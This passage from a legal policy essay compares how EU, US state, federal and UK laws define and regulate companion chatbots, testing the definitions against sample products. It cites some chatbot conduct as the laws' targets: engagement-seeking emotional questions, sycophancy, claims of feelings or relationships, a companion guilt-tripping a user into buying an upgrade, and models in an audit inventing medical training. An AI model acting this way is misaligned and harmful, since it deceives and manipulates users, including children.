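The second element mixes all three kinds of definition. "Intended" concerns purpose, and the Commission explains interaction partly as a capability. In practice, though, the test is whether the system has a two-way exchange with a person, which need not be friendly, lasting or personal. The Commission's examples of covered systems include companions, robotic pets, customer-support chatbots and coding agents.

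Proof is therefore easy in most cases, because a regulator can type a question and see whether the system answers. AI agents that act outside the chat are harder to assess, because a provider may not know whom they will contact. An assistant that books a table interacts with its owner and perhaps also with someone at the restaurant. When a provider cannot tell in advance, the European Commission wants it to design the agent so that the agent identifies itself whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

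An operator could try to avoid the definition by placing an employee between the system and the customer. If the employee reads and checks each AI draft before sending it, the exchange is no longer direct. Under the guidelines, the mere possibility of human review is not enough, so an employee who approves hundreds of messages an hour without reading them should not exempt the operator. The loophole is therefore small, because the operator has to pay for real checking.

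The definition covers many harmless systems, but the duty is light. A coding agent loses little by saying that it is an AI. The same scope would be much harder to defend for a rule that required age checks or banned a product. The scope is also awkward at the edge, because the Commission accepts that a single question and answer can be an interaction, yet excludes single-turn route planners. The difference presumably lies in whether the reply has a "genuine conversational or responsive character", and a provider could dispute what that phrase means.

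A definition that requires AI would again exclude Anna, which is a rule-based system. To cover Anna, a drafter needs a definition without that requirement, such as the one in Vermont's bills, which covers any automated system that simulates conversation. Gluck and Fryc note that this wording may also cover older customer-service tools and scripted decision trees. That breadth is an advantage in a law against posing as a nurse.

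### New York's hybrid

New York's first companion law has been in force since 5 November 2025, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Gluck and Fryc class it as behaviour-based, but the text, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Section 1700* (2025), also requires a design purpose. An AI companion is a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing all of the following:

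1. retaining information on earlier interactions and the user's preferences, to personalise the exchange and keep the user engaged;
2. asking unprompted emotion-based questions that go beyond a direct response to the user;
3. sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The word "and" joins these three behaviours, so an enforcer must prove all three as well as the company's purpose. Chat histories can show that the system remembers, asks questions and keeps up a personal conversation. They are only indirect evidence of why the company built it that way, so the enforcer may also need the company's own documents. The section doesn't require a court to infer the purpose from the behaviour, but a court could do so, since a company that programs all three will struggle to explain what else they were for.

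An operator can easily escape Section 1700 by removing just one of the four features it requires. Mia can keep notes on a user's divorce and discuss it every night for a year without counting as an AI companion, as long as it never raises the user's feelings first. Virginia's and Tennessee's bills, which otherwise follow New York's approach, narrow this gap by dropping the requirement that the unprompted questions be about emotions.

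New York's definition has these gaps, but it produces very few false positives. A general-purpose assistant may well remember a user, discuss personal troubles and end an answer by asking how the user feels, but it falls outside section 1700 unless its maker designed it to simulate a relationship. ChatGPT is therefore probably a companion chatbot under California's law but not an AI companion under New York's 2025 law, although the two states were responding to much the same worries.

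### Put the behaviour in the scope or in the duty

Under section 1700, asking users unprompted questions about their emotions helps to make a product an AI companion. An operator that drops these questions may improve the product slightly, but it is also no longer covered by the law, so it doesn't have to tell users that they are talking to an AI or maintain a protocol for those who mention suicide. Tobey and colleagues found both duties in all twelve state laws.

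The legislature could instead cover a wide range of chatbots and restrict unsolicited emotional questions directly. An operator that dropped the questions would then comply with one rule but still be subject to the rest. New York made this change within a year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B (New York State Senate, 2026) on 28 October 2026. Unsolicited emotional questions helped to define a companion in the 2025 law, and the new law lists them as unsafe for minors, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out in a critique reported by Brinsa (2026) in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*.

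S9051B covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition requires no design purpose, memory or ability to meet social needs. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) cautions that neither the bill nor the governor's press release settles whether general-purpose assistants are covered. No court has ruled on the question, but it is hard to see how the definition could exclude an assistant such as ChatGPT. The exclusions are narrow, since a customer-service bot is excluded only if it cannot respond on other topics.

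The Business Council of New York State objected to this breadth in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo about an earlier version of the bill. It argued that the bill would cover language-learning apps, shopping assistants and research tools, and that none of these pose the dangers of a companion. It also complained that the bill banned words such as "I" and "me", so a shopping assistant could not say "I found three options for you". The signed law has no such ban and allows that sentence. But an assistant that tells a fourteen-year-old "I love the blue one" may have expressed a human emotion and a personal opinion, both of which the law restricts.

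The shopping assistant example shows that when a law has a wide scope, whether the assistant is a companion matters less than whether each item on the list describes something no chatbot should do to a child. That is a better question for a legislature to debate, because an operator cannot avoid the restrictions by renaming the product, and legislators can fix a restriction that goes too far without exempting companions. A wide scope does make every drafting mistake more serious, because a badly worded item applies to tutors and coding tools as well as to Mia.

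### New York's twelve features

The statute lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" without sorting them by concern, and some raise more than one. For instance, a chatbot that claims to be a child's friend may deceive the child and make it harder for the child to leave.

| Main concern | What a chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| Deception | Suggest that it is a human being or human character, is alive, or experiences human emotions |
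| Deception | State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role of authority |
| Deception | Deceive minors about its mechanical and non-sentient nature |
| Dependency | Raise the user's emotions unprompted, in a way that goes beyond a direct response |
| Dependency | Use health details or other personal matters that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session |
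| Dependency | Encourage secrecy about the conversations, isolation, or not seeking help from professionals or suitable adults |
| Dependency | Put user engagement ahead of its safety guardrails |
| Dependency | Simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in any other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation |
| Manipulation | Present output as its personal opinion, or make an emotional appeal |
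| Manipulation | Flatter the user or behave sycophantically |
| Other harm | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol |
| Other harm | Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material |

The law's protections for minors also apply to adults who have not passed an age check. An operator may offer these features only if it does not know the user to be under eighteen and has used an approved method to check the user's age. The second condition stops an operator from avoiding the law by never asking anyone's age. Until the attorney general's rules are in force, the operator can accept a user's own statement of age only from users who say they are minors. It must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that does not require government identification or that keeps the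 user anonymous to the operator.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, so the wording of each item matters a lot. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Justine Gluck said that several categories are broad or undefined, which raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa reports that one of the Forum's examples is a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that". This could be encouragement or flattery, and it may also suggest that the chatbot feels pride. A child who has just disclosed something painful might need to hear it, but the law gives the operator a reason to leave it out.

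The memory rule is more precise, but it can forbid something useful. In another of the Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The rule may prevent the chatbot from using what it learned to warn the child. It would also stop a chatbot from asking a minor on Thursday evening how an exam went, if the minor had mentioned the exam earlier in the week. That result is closer to what the legislature wanted. An exception for safety warnings would allow the allergy warning without weakening the rule much. The statute also doesn't define "session", so an operator cannot be sure whether a chat that a child leaves open over lunch is one session or two.

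It is unclear how many bad replies make a violation. The law restricts design features that generate certain outputs "at any point" in an interaction, and the Forum worries that one unexpected output could be enough. An operator could argue that a freak reply is not a design feature because nobody designed it. This argument has some force, since the law prohibits providing features, not sending messages. But "at any point" was presumably meant to stop operators from arguing that their replies are good on average. California's SB 1119, also signed in 2026, generally requires "reasonable measures" instead, which gives a careful company more protection.

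A list can also miss cases. New York plainly restricts "I'll miss you" because it suggests a human emotion and makes an emotional appeal. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" does neither, so to restrict it, the attorney general would have to show that the line put engagement ahead of a safety guardrail, or add it to the list by regulation.

Reports differ on when S9051B takes effect. The bill's text gives 1 January 2027, as do ABC News and LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Bot Mutiny mentions an unnamed news report that gave 1 June 2027, and a press release in which the governor promised the restrictions only "in the coming months". It also says a memo accompanying the governor's approval might change the date. A memo cannot amend a statute by itself, but New York governors sometimes sign bills on the understanding that the legislature will amend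 them later. Unless the legislature changes the date, the law takes effect on 1 January, and operators should plan for that.

### Connecticut's foreseeable capability

Connecticut's law also starts with a broad definition, but it uses capability to decide what a company may offer. As Tobey and colleagues describe the law, nobody may offer a companion bot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. These include offering mental-health services, with tightly defined exceptions. The list of harmful interactions is broader than those in the other eleven states' laws they reviewed, though their review did not yet include S9051B.

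The word "capable" has different legal consequences in California and Connecticut. In California, SB 243 covers a capable chatbot and requires its operator to give notices and keep a suicide protocol. Connecticut's rule bars companies from offering minors a chatbot with any of the listed capabilities, even if no child has had a harmful conversation with it. An enforcer in New York would look for a feature that generates the forbidden output, and the obvious evidence would be a record of that output, while an enforcer in Connecticut can rely on what the product could do on the day the company offered it.

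This lets a state act before anyone gets hurt, which is the best argument for it. But a language model can produce almost any kind of text if a user tries hard enough, so "capable of", read literally, would keep nearly every general-purpose assistant away from minors. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" has to narrow the rule, and it may not narrow it much, because any AI company can foresee that some teenager will try to get harmful responses. A court could make the rule workable by asking whether the harmful exchange is foreseeable in ordinary use by a minor, including the usual attempts to get around safeguards, rather than after hours of expert effort. A legislature that copies Connecticut would do better to write that test into the statute.

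Most of the evidence will come from testing. If a company's own testers pose as a thirteen-year-old before launch and the bot offers them therapy, the company can hardly claim later that this was unforeseeable. Skipping the tests would not protect the company, because the standard is what was reasonably foreseeable, not what the company knew.

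## Test the definition on real products

A drafter can find many of a definition's faults before enactment by testing it on existing products. The drafter first writes down which products the law ought to cover, before rereading the definition, because it is easy to rationalize whatever answer the wording gives. The drafter then collects the facts that definitions depend on: the operator's instructions, what the product remembers, whether it messages users first, how far it will go off topic with a user, and how the company advertises it. The drafter checks exclusions last, since a product needs one only if the definition covers it. If two sensible lawyers could disagree about a result, the drafter marks it as contested even when one answer is more likely, because the operator has to plan for both.

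The six products below are typical of their kinds, and all run on language models.

- The *helpdesk bot* answers questions about orders and returns for a shoe retailer. Its instructions tell it to be friendly and stay on the subject.
- The *general-purpose assistant* remembers its users and will talk about anything.
- The *romantic companion* is Mia, who often asks how the user feels without being prompted.
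- The *video-game character* is an innkeeper in a medieval fantasy who makes up her own lines and remembers what the player has done.
- The *smart speaker* plays music, sets timers, chats, and knows the household by name.
- The *school tutor* teaches several subjects to thirteen-year-olds, remembers what each pupil finds hard, and asks how they feel about the next test.

The table uses the GUARD Act text that the Senate Judiciary Committee reported in May 2026. Gluck and Fryc classed the bill as function-based, but this version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) no longer defines an AI companion by what the developer designed the product to do. A chatbot now qualifies if it simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction with the user. It must do so either by showing lasting affection or engaging in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user", or by keeping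 up a persona and presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or "social entity". The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026), from April, still depends on what the product "is designed to encourage or facilitate".

| Product | California SB 243 | New York section 1700 | GUARD Act, Senate text | EU Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk bot | Contested | No | Contested | Yes |
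| General-purpose assistant | Probably yes | Probably no | Contested | Yes |
| Romantic companion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video-game character | Contested | No | Contested | Yes |
| Smart speaker | Contested | No | Contested | Yes |
| School tutor | Contested | Contested | Contested | Yes |

Article 50(1) covers all six products because each has a two-way exchange with a person, although the Act waives the notice when the person is obviously dealing with AI. Section 1700 is the clearest test. Its definition covers only systems that ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, which excludes the helpdesk bot, the innkeeper and the speaker.

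### A helpdesk bot that consoles a customer

Suppose a woman tells the shoe retailer's bot that she bought a pair for her father, that he died on Sunday, and that she would like to return them. The bot says it is so sorry for her loss and explains how to send the shoes back. She replies that she doesn't know how she will get through the week. Nobody at the company planned for this message, but the helpdesk runs on a general-purpose model that can easily respond to it, and the bot spends ten minutes comforting her.

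SB 243 excludes bots "used only for" customer service, a business's operational purposes, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, or technical assistance, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025). A version of the bill summarised by the California State Assembly excluded only customer service.

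The retailer keeps its exemption if "used" refers to its purpose in running the bot, but it might lose the exemption over one grieving customer if "used" refers to what customers do with the bot. The first reading is more sensible, because a single customer's messages should not change a company's legal position. But it would let an operator write "customer service" on a product that people mostly use for companionship. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, thinks that a bot used primarily for customer service could still fall within the law if it can also meet social needs. It advises companies to consider limiting what their bots can do or clearly documenting their primary purpose. Documentation would help mainly if "used" refers to the company's purpose.

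New York's 2026 law, S9051B, has a stricter test. The text published by the New York State Senate exempts a bot for customer service, efficiency, research or technical assistance only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Only systems that a business uses internally or for employee productivity are exempt without meeting this condition. The helpdesk bot spent ten minutes offering comfort, which shows that it can respond on other topics. The retailer would therefore have to observe all twelve restrictions with any customer who has not passed an age check. Saying "I'm so sorry for your loss" arguably breaks the first restriction, because it suggests that the bot feels a human emotion.

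A general model instructed to discuss only shoes is still able to discuss grief. The retailer could add a filter that catches off-topic messages before they reach the model and answers them with a fixed line. That would work for a question about football, but the woman's first message was about both a return and a death. Read literally, "unable" describes a scripted bot like Anna, which S9051B doesn't cover because it generates nothing. A court would probably have to treat a bot as "unable" if it resists ordinary attempts to change the subject.

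The condition could also discourage retailers from helping customers in crisis. A bot that can discuss only shoes cannot respond to a customer who mentions suicide. If the retailer adds a message with a helpline number, the bot now covers another topic on a strict reading. Regulators are unlikely to sue over that, but a cautious lawyer might still advise leaving the message out. A drafter who copies New York's exclusion should add that a bot can make a crisis referral without losing the exclusion.

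The GUARD Act excludes a bot that gives only "contextualized replies" and cannot respond on "a range of topics" outside a narrow purpose. This is a little more forgiving, since one sympathetic reply hardly amounts to a range of topics. If the bot does not qualify for the exclusion, the dispute is whether its reply to the customer's emotional disclosure simulated an emotional interaction. EFF, a digital-rights group, warns that a customer-service bot's efforts to empathise may bring it within the definition, and notes that human-run helpdesks have long responded to frustrated customers with sympathy. If the definition covers the bot, the retailer would have to verify ages and turn minors away, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation.

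### The innkeeper and the speaker

SB 243 has a separate exclusion for video games. According to ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025), it covers a bot that is limited to replies about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on other topics. An innkeeper character qualifies as long as she talks only about ale and dragons. If the writers give her a brother who killed himself and the player asks about him, her answer is about both the game and self-harm, and she could lose the exclusion. Her operator could still argue that an innkeeper does not meet anyone's social needs, but that argument is weaker if she remembers the player for a hundred hours and always acts pleased to see them.

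Under the GUARD Act, the innkeeper plainly has a lasting persona and holds herself out as a fictional character. It is contested whether she simulates a relationship "with the user" or only with the knight the user is playing. The narrow-purpose exclusion might apply, although life in a medieval village covers a fairly broad range of topics, including religion, war, money and marriage.

S9051B creates a bigger problem for the game because it has no exclusion for games. One of its unsafe features is output suggesting that the system is a "real or fictional individual or character that is human". The innkeeper is a fictional human, so the bill, read literally, prohibits a game from letting her improvise with a fourteen-year-old in New York. The studio could write all her lines in advance, check players' ages, or perhaps make her obviously mechanical. Probably few legislators had this in mind,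 and a drafter who had tested the definition on a game would have noticed it.

California's exclusion for smart speakers covers a stand-alone device that works as a voice-activated assistant, provided it does not sustain a relationship or produce output likely to elicit an emotional response. A speaker that only sets timers qualifies. One that greets a widower every morning and asks about his garden probably doesn't. The emotional-response test is also strange for a device that tells jokes and bedtime stories, since both are meant to elicit emotion. Because the exclusion applies to the device, the same assistant could be exempt on a kitchen speaker but covered on the owner's phone.

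The GUARD Act would cover the speaker if it presented itself as a "social entity" while simulating a relationship or emotional interaction. The bill does not define that term, so a name and a pleasant voice might be enough, or the speaker might have to present itself as a friend.

### The tutor

None of SB 243's exclusions mentions education. The operator of an AI tutor could claim the exclusion for "productivity and analysis related to source information", but that fits a tool that summarises a textbook better than one that encourages a pupil not to give up. Crowell & Moring list "study buddy" chatbots, which support students emotionally and keep up an ongoing dialogue, among the products that could qualify as companions.

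The tutor is also the only contested product under section 1700. It remembers the pupil and asks unprompted questions about emotions, such as "How are you feeling about Thursday's test?" Its conversations become personal if the pupil talks about trouble at home and the tutor asks about it the next day. The company would say that it designed the tutor to teach fractions and made it friendly to keep children working. An enforcer would answer that a teacher and pupil also have a human relationship. The company has the better argument unless its documents describe the tutor as a friend.

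The Senate's GUARD text has the most serious consequence for a tutor, a ban on use by minors. A thirteen-year-old who types "I'm stupid and I hate this" has made an emotional disclosure. If the tutor's encouragement simulates an emotional interaction, the tutor is an AI companion, and the operator must keep out all minors, which means every pupil. A tutor that can discuss only algebra might qualify for the narrow-purpose exclusion, but one that teaches history, biology and literature would have difficulty qualifying, even though it is probably more useful to a school.

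S9051B allows the tutor but restricts what it can say and remember. The Business Council of New York State complained that an earlier version had no exemption for education, and the signed version has none either. The Council gave the example of a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer", which the law may treat as a personal opinion. The tutor can say "That answer is correct" instead. The memory rule is harder to work around. If a pupil's trouble with fractions counts as "personal to the user", the tutor cannot use what it learned about it yesterday, and much of a tutor's job is remembering where a pupil got stuck. An exception for records of schoolwork would solve this without letting the tutor store what the pupil told it about home.

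### The general-purpose assistant

Most people would agree that a law on companions should cover Mia but not the helpdesk. They disagree about the assistant because the same person may use it as both, asking it to fix a spreadsheet and later talking to it about a divorce.

ZwillGen, a law firm, concludes that SB 243 probably covers any language model that can hold a conversation over several turns and show human-like qualities when prompted. The productivity exclusion doesn't exempt ChatGPT, because people also use it for other things. Section 1700 probably doesn't cover ChatGPT, because of the section's design requirement.

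The GUARD cell is contested because the committee changed the bill so that it no longer depends on design. Under the earlier version, OpenAI could point to what it built ChatGPT for. Now an enforcer can start from the midnight conversation, in which the user plainly made emotional disclosures. Whether the assistant simulated an emotional interaction depends on its reply, which may differ from one night to the next. "Here are three family lawyers near you" does not simulate one, but "I'm here for you, always" very likely does.

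EFF says the committee narrowed the bill, which is true for most products. The original required accounts and age checks for every AI chatbot, and EFF had warned that a teenager trying to return a product could lose access to an ordinary customer-service chat. The new text limits those checks to companions. But for a general-purpose assistant, removing the design test may have widened the definition of a companion. The ban also applies to the whole product. If a few kinds of conversation make the assistant a companion, a sixteen-year-old loses access to all of it, including homework help, unless the operator builds a separate version for minors.

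How much this matters depends on how many people use assistants this way. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports a 2025 survey by McStay and Vian Bakir, who screened 1,279 British teenagers aged 13 to 18 and found that 1,009 (79%) had used an AI companion. Of those users, 78% reported using ChatGPT, a third used a companion on most days, and just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* cites a similar figure from Common Sense Media, which found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion.

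The UK has about five million people aged 13 to 18. If the sample is representative, close to four million of them have used a companion and about two million have confided something serious to one. These figures count anyone who has ever done so, whether once or every night, so they don't show how many teenagers have a relationship with a companion or what share of conversations are emotional. The survey does show that a law covering only products sold as companions would miss the product teenagers most often use for this purpose.

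The survey also offers indirect evidence of whether users set out to find a relationship. The most common reason for using a companion was getting advice, followed by entertainment and curiosity. Romance and sex came last, at around 5%. Far more teenagers had confided in an AI than had come for romance, which means many of those who confided must have come for something else. The survey does not show how many became attached or how many were looking for a friend.

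### Romance or intimate functionality

These figures matter for British policy. In June 2026 the government announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and a ban on social media for under-16s. It also said it would restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on other AI chatbots, but it has not defined that phrase.

McStay, a professor of technology and society at Bangor University, argues that the second part matters more. If the rule covers only features designed for sexually explicit interaction, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may fall outside it, although people use them as companions. A chatbot with no erotic content can still tell a lonely teenager that no one else will understand them. He also notes that the government has already raised concerns, in its product-safety guidance for schools, about systems that imply emotions or personhood, try to build personal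 relationships, flatter the user or prolong use.

He proposes to define intimate functionality by *emulated empathy*. A system has weak empathy if it detects a person's emotional state and responds to it without feeling anything. Strong empathy, the human kind, adds feeling, solidarity and a sense of responsibility. A system has emulated empathy if it has only weak empathy but is built to appear to have strong empathy. In the survey, 77% of teenage users knew that AI cannot feel, but 56% believed that AI companions can genuinely think.

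The definition comes with remedies, set out in IEEE 7014.1-2026, a technical standard published in June. McStay chaired the group that wrote it, and its 29 recommendations cover general-purpose systems that emulate empathy. Operators would explain weak empathy when a user signs up and again during long sessions. The interface would mark simulated support as simulated, and the system would check for early signs of dependency and steer distressed users towards human help. The standard has no legal force unless regulators refer to it in their codes or guidance.

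McStay is right that a definition limited to romance misses most of the use he measured. But his own concept, emulated empathy, would be far too broad a test of which products to ban for minors. He finds it in every general-purpose assistant tuned to sound warm, and the helpdesk bot's condolences would count as well. The concept works better as a reason for graded duties. The retailer might only have to give a notice, while an assistant that a teenager confides in every night would have to explain itself repeatedly and watch for signs of trouble. McStay concedes that empathic design is extraordinarily hard to define in a statute, and that well-funded developers could argue that their products fall just outside the definition.

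The government's narrower rule still has merit. Sexual role-play with a child is objectionable even if only 5% of the nearly four million teenage users, about 200,000 people, come for romance or sex. A ban on such role-play is also relatively easy to write and popular across parties, as McStay acknowledges. Britain could pass that ban now and take longer over the duties for general assistants.

### The objection that broad laws remove useful tools

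Business and policy groups object that broad definitions take good products away from children. The Business Council of New York State argued that the greatest loss would fall on students from poorer families, who may rely on an AI tutor because they cannot afford a human one. ITIF, a technology think tank, argues in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the federal bill is a ban that cuts parents out, and that companions can serve minors as therapists, tutors or coaches. EFF cites an isolated teenager who practises social interaction with a chatbot, and a deployed military parent who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child.

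There is some evidence of benefit. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions a Stanford study of young adults who used a companion chatbot, 3% of whom said it had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts. This figure reflects what users believed, and it doesn't show what a person or another service might have done for them. But a legislature that considers the deaths in the lawsuits should also consider these reports.

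The objection also persuaded California governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, the same day he signed another chatbot law, SB 243. AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangers. Newsom warned that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban". Connecticut has since adopted a rule in much the same form. In September 2026, Newsom instead signed a law that, according to the Associated Press, requires developers to assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the September laws also limit chatbot sessions.

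Supporters of New York's law can reply that it removes features and leaves the products available. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a Common Sense Media fact sheet backing the bill, describes a prohibition on providing unsafe features to minors. The tutor can keep teaching if it stops flattering its pupils and claiming to have feelings. This answers much of the Business Council's complaint, but not the part about memory. The same reply doesn't apply to the Senate's GUARD Act, which excludes minors from any product that meets the definition.

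Operators may still decide that redesign is not worth the risk. EFF expects small developers facing large penalties and vague terms to block younger users or switch off conversational features, and the same could happen in New York, where the penalty is $25,000 per violation. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, recommends clear definitions with carve-outs, along with parental controls and an optional device setting that marks the user as a child. Clearer definitions would help the tutor and the innkeeper. Carve-outs by product type do little for the general-purpose assistant, which can be a tutor, an innkeeper and Mia in one evening, so the legislature has to decide which of its behaviours to restrict.

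## Set the trigger for deception

A rule against deception has to specify the false belief it targets, because a notice that corrects one belief can leave another intact. The word "AI" on Mia's profile will stop most users from thinking she is a 26-year-old woman, but not from thinking she misses them while they are at work. Four false beliefs matter most, and a system produces each through different behaviour.

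| False belief | Behaviour that produces it | Does "This is an AI" correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system is human | It says so, denies being an AI or dodges the question. A human name, photo or hesitant voice can do the same without any claim. | Yes, if the user notices |
| It has feelings | It reports emotions as its own, as in "I feel sad when you go" | Only for users who already think that no AI can feel |
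| It stands in a relationship with the user | It claims a bond or makes promises, as in "I'll always be here for you" | Rarely |
| It holds a professional licence | It claims a qualification or describes training it never had | Not reliably |

The belief in a relationship is the hardest to call false, because someone who talks to Mia every night does have some kind of relationship with the app. The mistake is to think the relationship is mutual, so that Mia has chosen this user and will keep a promise to be there next year, when the operator could retire the app at any time. A system's manner can encourage this mistake. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a relationship-seeking AI raised every measure of attachment, including how well users felt it understood them.

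A claim to a licence is much easier to check, since a regulator can look in a register. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports an audit of 19,200 responses from sixteen models that anyone can download. When the auditors gave the models professional personas and asked how they had gained their knowledge, some described medical school, surgical residencies and clinical experience. A patient who knows that a chatbot is an AI may still take "I'm licensed" to mean that some authority has approved it.

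*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates questions about identity from questions about roles. "Are you a human?" needs a truthful answer whatever the persona, because nothing can be both a human and an AI. "Are you my girlfriend?" and "Are you a maths tutor?" concern roles, and the system may say yes. This works for the tutor, since anything that teaches maths is a tutor of sorts. It would work badly for Anna, the scripted nurse. She can perform the role of a nurse, but whether she has a licence is a question of fact, just like whether she is human. A drafter who borrows the distinction should therefore require a truthful answer about the licence too.

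### The red flag and the counterfeit person

The idea that machines should identify themselves is older than current chatbots. *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) took it from Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of a motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh, a computer scientist, proposed a law that would require designers to make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and require the systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction, even with another machine.

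Walsh tried the idea on Siri, Apple's voice assistant. When he asked whether it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status. When he asked whether it was an AI, it called the question rather personal. He conceded that few people thought Siri was human. But his five-year-old daughter had a doll that answered questions through Siri, and he wasn't sure she understood that the answers came from a phone.

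He also conceded that the red flag rule, which Britain dropped in 1896, had restricted cars more than safety required, partly to the benefit of the railways. He still thought the public deserved a warning while a technology was new, and he expected that society might repeal his law once AI was commonplace. He thought the law would have drawbacks too, since interactive fiction might be more engaging, and robot companions for the elderly might work better, if the machine could pass for a person.

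Daniel Dennett, the philosopher behind the intentional stance, wanted much harsher rules. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, in which he urged governments to outlaw making or passing along "counterfeit people". He thought such fakes would damage trust in general, even if people learned to expose individual ones. He proposed a watermark that phones and computers would detect, like the pattern that protects most banknotes, with "horrific penalties" for disabling it. He also wanted makers to be liable for any misuse of their products.

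Some readers of the site thought this was inconsistent with Dennett's willingness to treat a chatbot as having beliefs. Others answered that he had never equated having beliefs with being a person. Someone can hold that a chatbot has beliefs and also that it should not pose as human, so a legislator can ban the impersonation without deciding whether chatbots have beliefs.

European law now resembles parts of both proposals. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires something like Walsh's announcement. Article 50(2) requires something like Dennett's watermark: providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Generative systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Act does not adopt Dennett's ban. Even if it did, the ban would not cover Mia, because a companion clearly labelled as AI is not a counterfeit person, however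 much affection it professes.

### Why a companion escapes California's bot law

The California Legislature's *Bots* (2018), an early disclosure rule, makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California. The rule applies only when several conditions are all met, and a companion app does not meet most of them.

A "bot" under this law is an automated online account where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" do not come from a person. That describes a fake social media profile, which is what the legislature had in mind. Richard Schwartz, a lawyer, recounts in ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* that a Senate analysis of the bill cited more than 131,000 Twitter messages from Russian agents. Mia is not obviously an account, since the account belongs to the user and gives access to Mia. Schwartz adds that a support account might fall outside the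 definition if an employee takes over after a few automated questions. "Online" covers websites and apps, so the law also seems to exclude an ordinary phone call from a machine.

Schwartz also writes that the law applies only to bots on platforms with at least ten million users, but the enacted text does not support this. It defines such platforms only to specify that the law puts no duty on their service providers.

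The intent requirement is even harder to meet. An enforcer must prove that the person using the bot intended to mislead someone about its artificial identity, and did so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message, in order to encourage a sale or purchase or influence a vote. If a bot poses as a young mother and correctly says that a certain pushchair folds with one hand, its operator can argue that the content of the message was true.

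A clear and conspicuous disclosure removes all liability under the bot law. With "AI" at the top of every screen, Mia could tell a user that she will cry all night unless he upgrades to the premium plan. This is an unsupported claim about feelings, made to sell something. The law doesn't prohibit it because it only covers deception about whether the speaker is artificial.

Schwartz mentions other laws that might help, such as those on fraud and unfair competition. But the bot law specifies no penalty, and he thinks courts are unlikely to let private citizens sue under it. A legislative committee expected enforcement to cost the state tens of thousands of dollars, which he estimates would pay for less than one full-time lawyer a year.

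Requiring both kinds of intent narrows the law, which makes it easier to defend against a free-speech challenge. The requirement fits the case of a propagandist who sets up a thousand accounts to look like voters, but not that of a language model, which can claim to be human when nobody at the company planned or wanted it to. A rule for chatbots therefore has to start from what the system told the user.

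### The European notice

Article 50(1) requires no proof of intent. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a phrase from EU consumer law. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider should first work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside the target market, and then what an average member of that audience would notice. The Commission would limit the exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough, and a provider cannot rely on the exception if children or other vulnerable people can use the system and would find its nature less obvious.

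A coding assistant available only to professional developers needs no notice. Neither does the innkeeper in a single-player game, if everyone can tell that no other person can join. She probably does need a notice in an online game where some of the villagers are human players. The retailer's helpdesk bot also needs one, because the guidelines list helpdesks among the products that fail the test.

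Providers can choose the form of the notice, within limits. The word "assistant" is too vague, because it is also a job that people hold. "Services on this website use AI" doesn't identify which ones. Neither a sentence in the terms and conditions nor a chime at the start of a phone call is enough on its own.

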